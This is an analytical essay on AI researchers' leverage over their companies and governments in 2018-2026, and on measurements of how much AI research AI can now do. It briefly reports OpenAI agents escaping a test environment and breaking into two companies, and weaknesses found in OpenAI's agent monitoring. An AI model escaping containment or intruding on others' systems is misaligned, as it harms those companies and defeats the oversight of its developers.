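In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, roughly 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen resigned.

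Google told staff in June that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The concession cost Google little compared with its revenue. The contract was initially worth at least $9 million, and some managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, but Google's parent company had taken in $111 billion in 2017. Losing even a few good AI researchers to a competitor might have cost Google more than giving up the contract.

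The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other suppliers. By 2025 one of them, the software company Palantir, had a Maven contract worth up to about $1.3 billion. Google also became less tolerant of protest, dismissing about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with Israel's government. In February 2025 it dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work. The Maven protest therefore changed what Google did for several years, but had little lasting effect on what the American armed forces could buy.

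### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees soon signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs to all of them.

The threat was unusually credible because the staff could move together, keep most of their colleagues and continue the same research. The board would still have controlled OpenAI's existing models, but it would have had almost nobody to improve them. Altman returned four days after the board dismissed him, and most of the directors responsible left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes this to heavy pressure from investors as well as the employees' revolt.

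The employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed if Altman had not returned. Others may have signed out of loyalty, or because nearly everyone around them had.

This is the clearest example of AI staff overruling the people formally in charge, because the board could not enforce a decision that almost all the staff opposed. But they used this power on behalf of their chief executive, against the board of a non-profit that was supposed to put humanity's interests before investors'. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, so it would be unfair to say that the staff simply chose money over safety.

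### Resignations and warnings

Individual researchers have had less success when they left in protest. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. The State of AI reports that Anthropic made no public response when Coxon, an employee, later resigned. It adds that a company that recruits people worried about extinction will sometimes employ people who act on that worry.

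Owning shares in their employer can make it expensive for researchers to speak out. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after public criticism.

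Researchers have also tried to influence legislation. In 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which protects employees who report serious risks. Former OpenAI staff had campaigned for such protection, so the law may be a modest success for them, though many other groups also wanted it.

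### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to resist the same demands. This was a sensible response to the weakness of the Maven protest, since a refusal by Anthropic would achieve little if its rivals accepted the work. The letter did not threaten a strike or mass resignations. Its signatories were well under 1% of the two companies' combined workforce, though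 probably a much larger share of their AI researchers.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the agreement respected limits similar to Anthropic's, but many employees and customers thought the wording too weak, and the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned. A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. This was perhaps the closest the government came to yielding to pressure from AI staff, although customers were also cancelling their subscriptions and existing law already restricted such surveillance.

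Google's employees got less from their protest. In April, more than 600 of them asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. At about the same time, Google reportedly signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for any lawful purpose. The company had given up a military contract in 2018 after a similar protest. But the penalty for refusing had since grown much larger, because the government had just shown that it might try to drive away a company's other customers as well as cancel its contract.

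Anthropic itself went to court. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Some OpenAI and Google researchers had supported Anthropic in a legal brief. But a judge can take researchers' advice without depending on their work, so any protection Anthropic gets from the courts does not come from its staff's bargaining power.

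The dispute also tests how far the government will go when a company it needs refuses its terms. The government quickly found other suppliers. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks that stood out in Anthropic's filing. Researchers could still resign if the government took over an AI company, and their departures would show how many of them it needed.

### The request for a way to slow down

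On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that research if necessary. An early version had 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later.

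The signatories were far more senior than those in the earlier protests. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive and several of its other founders, and senior staff at Google. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they wanted help building the tools to slow development if it became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown.

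The employees who signed the letter also made no threats, and their employers mostly agreed with them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an OpenAI statement that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. A request that employers also support can impress a government, but it is weak evidence of what employees could achieve when their employers oppose them.

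According to the statement, competition is to blame because each company and country is afraid that others might overtake it if it slows down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, added that no single actor was willing to stop. Mowshowitz likewise interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

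The signatories themselves might have been able to slow the leading American companies. If only about 1,000 people are hard to replace, and many of them signed, a joint refusal to work on automated AI research could have delayed it without giving any one of these companies an advantage. But the companies could have given the work to less experienced staff and to AI, and researchers in China would have continued. Many signatories probably also wanted their own company to stay ahead in the meantime.

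A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training and that society might need more time to adapt. It is therefore hard to separate the signatures' influence from the incident's.

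In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that companies obtain for their own benefit. The administration had agreed voluntary commitments with the industry. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These measures may make the companies safer, but they fall well short of an international effort to build tools for slowing AI research.

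### What employees can vote on at Anthropic

Protest would matter less if employees had a formal say in how their company was run. Anthropic gives its staff an unusual kind of share, called Class E, which its founders cannot hold. But according to Anthropic's filing, these shares carry no right to profits and a vote "only on certain limited matters". Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes the vote as covering "specified protections".

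Most formal power over Anthropic lies with a trust and the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of its seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) explains that a general vote of shareholders elects the other three. The founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of that vote, however many ordinary shares the company sells. Employees can vote any ordinary shares they own, but the founders will normally outvote them. According to Lichtenberg, if the founders cannot reach a majority, their share's votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary votes. Employees' votes could then affect the result.

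Class E may matter most in a conflict over the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its charter gave other shareholders no way to overrule the trust (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), though the unpublished trust agreement may have given them one.

If Mowshowitz is right, employees could protect the trust by refusing to vote with the founders. They could also help the founders defeat a trust that tried to stop a profitable but dangerous project. The OpenAI revolt suggests they might do the latter, particularly if the project would raise the value of their shares. In either case, outsiders would have no vote and would depend on the employees' judgment.

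The staff have a say only over certain matters, and neither they nor the trust runs the company day to day. Stokel-Walker quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who found no explicit rule in the filing that management must defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. An engineer who objected to a release would still have to persuade the managers, resign or tell the public.

In its filing, Anthropic describes its people, and even Amodei's reputation, as a source of risk. Mowshowitz discusses the company's dependence on staff under the heading "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", which echoes a slogan OpenAI employees posted during the 2023 revolt. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and increasingly performs its research. Companies routinely warn about losing important employees in such documents, so the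 warning about Claude is more informative about how long Anthropic will depend on its staff.

### Why employers gave way more often than governments

Staff had the most success when they could hurt the person making the decision and that person could give them what they wanted cheaply.

| Episode | Share of workforce that joined | Main cost to the employer of agreeing | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
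| Project Maven, 2018 | about 5% of Google | a small contract | used other suppliers |
| Altman's return, 2023 | over 90% of OpenAI | the directors' own positions | stayed out of it |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | under 1% of Google and OpenAI | contracts, and a risk of retaliation | signed with Anthropic's rivals |
| Request for tools to slow AI, 2026 | unknown, but many leaders | very little | agreed voluntary commitments on other matters |

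When staff are in a dispute with their own company, rival employers strengthen their position, because staff can leave and take their knowledge with them. But rivals weaken staff in a dispute with a government, because the government can buy from another company. Suppose five companies offer equally good AI, and the staff of each have an even chance of making their company refuse a military contract. If the five outcomes are independent, all five companies refuse only about 3% of the time. Letters that circulate at several companies are meant to improve those odds by making each group of staff more confident that the others will join in.

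A ruler who controlled the country's only AI company would lose this advantage, and its researchers could deprive the government of new models by all stopping work at once. But they would have no other employer at home. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to quit believable, and nobody could make a similar offer to these researchers if the government barred them from leaving the country.

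Owning company shares gives researchers a good reason not to strike, since someone with $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if a strike lowers the price by 10%. But an employee who has sold those shares can afford to resign. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that a public listing could let staff sell shares they had earned, and Guggenheim reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for charitable uses for their wealth. Anthropic's founders have each promised to give away 80% of their stake. Money spent on charity or politics could preserve researchers' influence after AI has taken over their work, at least where the government respects their property.

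Most people who sign such letters are also easier to replace than the researchers Meta tried to hire. In 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed the *AI Open Letter* organised by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. They complained that the company was making them use AI while "investing in a future where it's easier to discard us". Amazon's chief executive had already said he expected to employ fewer people, and the company announced large job cuts before and after the letter. The few researchers who are hardest to replace have the most bargaining power, but they can often get what they want without joining a protest, and buying their loyalty costs a ruler little.

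Public disputes probably show only some of researchers' influence. A manager who expects good people to resign over a surveillance contract may never bid for it, so no protest letter or resignation follows. Anthropic's leaders may have been firmer with the Pentagon because they knew what their staff would think if they backed down. But this influence depends on managers believing that staff would leave and that the company could not do without them.

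## Measurements of how much AI research AI can do

Researchers' bargaining power will last only as long as AI cannot do their work. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but the companies also have stronger unreleased models and keep most of their research records secret. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave an outside group unusually wide access to its records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

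METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations and takes no pay for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

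METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where the criteria for success are clear in advance. The main published evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests into one number. The next table shows how much faster the index has risen since October 2025.

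| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

METR says the 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to these tests than other companies' models.

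METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for 80 percentage points of the 100% increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Human ideas may have been among them. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances that led to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, and concluded that they had received no significant help from AI.

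Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could speed up other AI developers. If that was the reason, Anthropic still regards particular ideas, as well as its chips, as part of its lead.

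METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. So in October 2026, AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, but Anthropic still needed people to do it.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

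Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In a public report in August, it put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report stated this with less certainty, and that METR derived a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 2 November, Rijo reports, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it told them that it had met it.

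Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had judged the day before that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one covered only that model, while the decision concerned the direction of the company's research.

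A company about to sell shares has some reason to exaggerate how fast it is moving, but it also has a reason not to, because crossing this threshold brings extra safety rules and more attention from regulators. METR's estimate is better evidence than Anthropic's announcement, since METR had less to gain from either answer. Even so, doubling the usual pace of research is far short of doing research without people.

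### Why writing the code is not doing the research

AI's share of the code at Anthropic is much larger than METR's estimate would suggest. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's stock market filing, puts it at 90% in its headline. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter count, covering only code that engineers add to the company's main codebase. It puts Claude's share at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

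Writing code is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose it takes 40% of the working week, and AI writes all the code. The other tasks, such as deciding which experiment to run and working out what the results mean, still take 60% of the old week, so the researcher can do at most 1.67 times as much work as before.

The amount of code is just as hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also goes into jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The fixes were useful, but no one would have spent the four years that the engineer in charge estimated a person would have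 needed to make them.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still thinks the figure implies a large gain in productivity. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents alone more than double how much researchers get done in every standard economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is not much better. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools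 have improved greatly since, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed.

Spending figures have a similar problem. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites the company's filing on Claude's use inside Anthropic. Valued at the prices customers pay, this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and in April it exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. But Anthropic doesn't pay those prices. Its customers paid almost seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving them, so if internal use cost the same to serve, its actual cost in April was about a seventh of the cash payroll. Even if Anthropic did spend more on Claude than on staff, that wouldn't show that Claude could do the work without them.

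### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast if AI has doubled the overall pace.

Progress comes partly from training models with more compute and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute three units, and so improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.

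Cotra also assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that research output rises with the square root of labour:

research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

Doubling output from the same compute then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the company would need even more labour. Cotra's rough guess is that AI has increased researchers' effective labour about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

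The square root is the weakest step, because it sets how well labour can substitute for compute, and Whitfill and Wu's data fitted two very different answers. METR's result is some evidence against the more pessimistic answer, that research effort can grow only as fast as compute, because faster labour could then hardly have doubled the pace. But the faster pace may also have come from Anthropic moving compute from other uses into experiments, and from AI helping it get more from each experiment.

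None of these figures measures how much research Anthropic could do without people. Under the earlier formula for human bottlenecks, a tenfold speed-up is possible while people still do 10% to 40% of the tasks, depending on how well other work can substitute for theirs. Leaving a frontier company's AI to continue the research for a few months without the company's researchers would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

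### Tests with a clear answer

Controlled tests come closer to that experiment because the AI has to work without help. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks.

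In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours. They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continued for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

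A 50% success rate is often enough when answers are easy to check. If attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time, and a computer can pick out the one that worked. Extra attempts help very little if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success and with no check between them, it succeeds only 3% of the time.

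Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

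Another test required agents to devise their own experiments. They had to find a way to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and a team of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but the compute cost only about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, where a company would need it.

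In a larger comparison, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026) set AI agents at Anthropic to work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can do original work once somebody has defined the fault and found a way to measure it, but not that the agents would have noticed a fault nobody had told them about.

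### Tests of judgment

AI has done worse at judging which research is worth doing. TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* describes Sarah Wang's November repeat of the test with newer models. Two of them did about as well as random guessing, and Astra did worse. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's score in August may have been partly luck. For the same reason, the repeat can't show that the newer models have worse judgment than the older ones. But it shows no sign of the rapid improvement that the same companies' models have made in programming.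 Experts agreed on only about three quarters of the pairs, so some pairs may have no right answer for a model to learn.

Anthropic tested judgment on a smaller scale, using records of its own researchers' work with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which choice was better. The best model in November 2025 made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

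These were all moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher made a poor choice at one step in ten, Claude would, at these rates, improve on the researcher at only about a quarter of all steps. It could be very useful as an adviser that flags apparent mistakes and still be a bad replacement for the researcher.

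In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested models on something closer to a whole job. Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of test scores.

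On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last fault is especially a problem for a company that wants AI to run its research, because a system that can't recognise better work than its own can't tell when to change course. Epoch's staff study the AI industry and do not build frontier models, so the tasks differ from those at Anthropic or OpenAI. Epoch's staff also set the grading standard, and other people might have graded more leniently.

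### Why the results differ

Most tests show that AI is as good as skilled people, or better, at work with a definite goal and a quick way to check the result. Results differ on how much progress it has made in choosing the goal and deciding whether a result matters. One explanation is how companies train models. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times, and a computer can reward the attempts that work. By contrast, a research proposal may take a team six months to test, and the team may still disagree about whether it was a good idea. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that the finding might not extend to work that is harder to check.

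Kinniment and colleagues found that AI is also improving at tasks that are hard to score. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged the results. In one case, an engineer showed Claude a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and within about two hours it had found the cause and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days. Claude had to work out its own approach, but everyone already knew the crashes were a problem and could see when they stopped.

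Anthropic argues that the missing judgment may matter less than people think. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer, arrive years apart. Most progress between them comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude already does well. On this view, a company could make a lot of progress with little human insight.

This is partly right, especially for a company's income, which needs only enough new ideas to keep up with rivals. But Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human researchers, which is evidence against it. A rival that kept its best people might also find an advance as important as the transformer. And choosing experiments well becomes more valuable as everything else gets faster, because a company could have a hundred promising experiments and enough compute for only ten. Anthropic says its employees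 now produce far more ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might completely fail to meet these goals, and he did not specify a test for either one.

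OpenAI probably met the first goal if an intern is someone who does well-defined work under a supervisor. By autumn 2026, leading public models could do tasks of this kind that take a skilled person several days, and interns don't normally have to choose between research proposals. GPT-6.2 Astra's 65% on Epoch's work would be poor for an employee but respectable for a student on a summer placement. If the goal was an intern who learns on the job and needs less supervision by the end of the summer, the tests don't show whether OpenAI met it. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI's own research has sped up.

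The second goal matters more for researchers' bargaining power. An intern still needs a supervisor, whereas a true automated researcher might not.

### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI will stop needing human researchers. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data in a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind. Two weeks later, Patel published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later date.

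| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029; median date of 2040 for full automation |

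The gap between these forecasts is large enough to matter to a ruler, although they are not all forecasts of the same event. If Todd is right, starting to train a researcher now would be pointless. If Erdil's median date is right, someone who joined an AI company at 26 could expect to be useful until 40.

The early forecasts depend on each speedup in AI progress causing further speedups. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads within a year to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). According to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of such obstacles, so outsiders can't judge how carefully METR ruled them out.

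Patel changed position because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The progress in mathematics is encouraging evidence that AI can have original ideas, since people had tried and failed for decades to solve some of the problems it solved. It is weaker evidence that AI can choose which problems to work on, because mathematicians had already decided that those problems were important, and a computer can check many of the proofs.

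Most earlier forecasts of AI progress were too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. The least accurate came from the public and from superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

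Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was too low, judging by METR's central estimate of about 2 times. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a 6% chance that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 would come true. The 6% estimate may still prove reasonable, since AI could speed up research more than Greenblatt expected without replacing researchers by then.

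Company leaders have erred in the other direction, by predicting progress too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude had written a little over 80% of the code in Anthropic's main codebase, and the share at most companies was probably well below that. His prediction was too early by about a year, which is little reason to expect human researchers to be safe from replacement until 2040.

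Todd's results are a good reason to move a forecast earlier. They are less useful for predicting the last stage of automation, because AI has surprised people most on test scores and revenue. A prediction in August that models would be no better at choosing research proposals by November would have been correct.

### Needed for their ability or kept by choice

People at Anthropic still do several parts of the research, for different reasons.

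| Part of the work | Who mostly does it | Why people are still involved |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Claude | to give directions |
| Running well-specified experiments | Claude, increasingly | to set the goal |
| Checking code | both | Claude misses many bugs |
| Choosing problems and judging results | people | AI is worse at it |
| Overseeing the design of a frontier model | people | the company has pledged it |

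Code review shows how these reasons can mix. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful. But it would have missed the other two thirds, and human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company could remove the bottleneck now by accepting more mistakes. In that sense it keeps human reviewers by choice, though a serious accident might make it regret removing them.

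Anthropic has also pledged in its amended filing not to let Claude design a frontier model without human oversight. The pledge would keep people involved even if Claude became a better researcher than they are. But oversight could mean anything from a large team that examines every experiment to a few managers who approve a plan, so a very small staff could satisfy the pledge. Competition will push Anthropic towards the smaller staff. Mowshowitz reads its business plan as depending on automating its own research, and any delay for human checks would give a less careful rival time to catch up.

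Companies also have a practical reason to keep people in this role. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system the company used, up to 21 July 2026, to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems. A company that can't fully trust software to monitor other software needs people to do it, whatever it has promised investors. It could still need them after it stops needing human ideas, because an AI that does brilliant research might still pursue the wrong aims.

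Overseers would have less bargaining power than the researchers who now choose the problems, because a company that needs only a person's approval can appoint someone else to give it. A government that controlled the company could choose loyal overseers or cancel the pledge, and the models would still improve. An overseer could still withhold approval or alert the public, which could matter a great deal in a country with courts and a free press, but much less in one without them.

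The people AI cannot yet replace are therefore mainly those who choose what to work on and recognise important results. The tests suggest that AI is still clearly worse than people at this, but they are small and only months old, and nobody has measured how much income a company would lose by leaving those decisions to AI. These people have probably always been a minority of research staff. As AI takes over the rest of the work, they become more valuable, and a company or ruler has fewer people to keep content.
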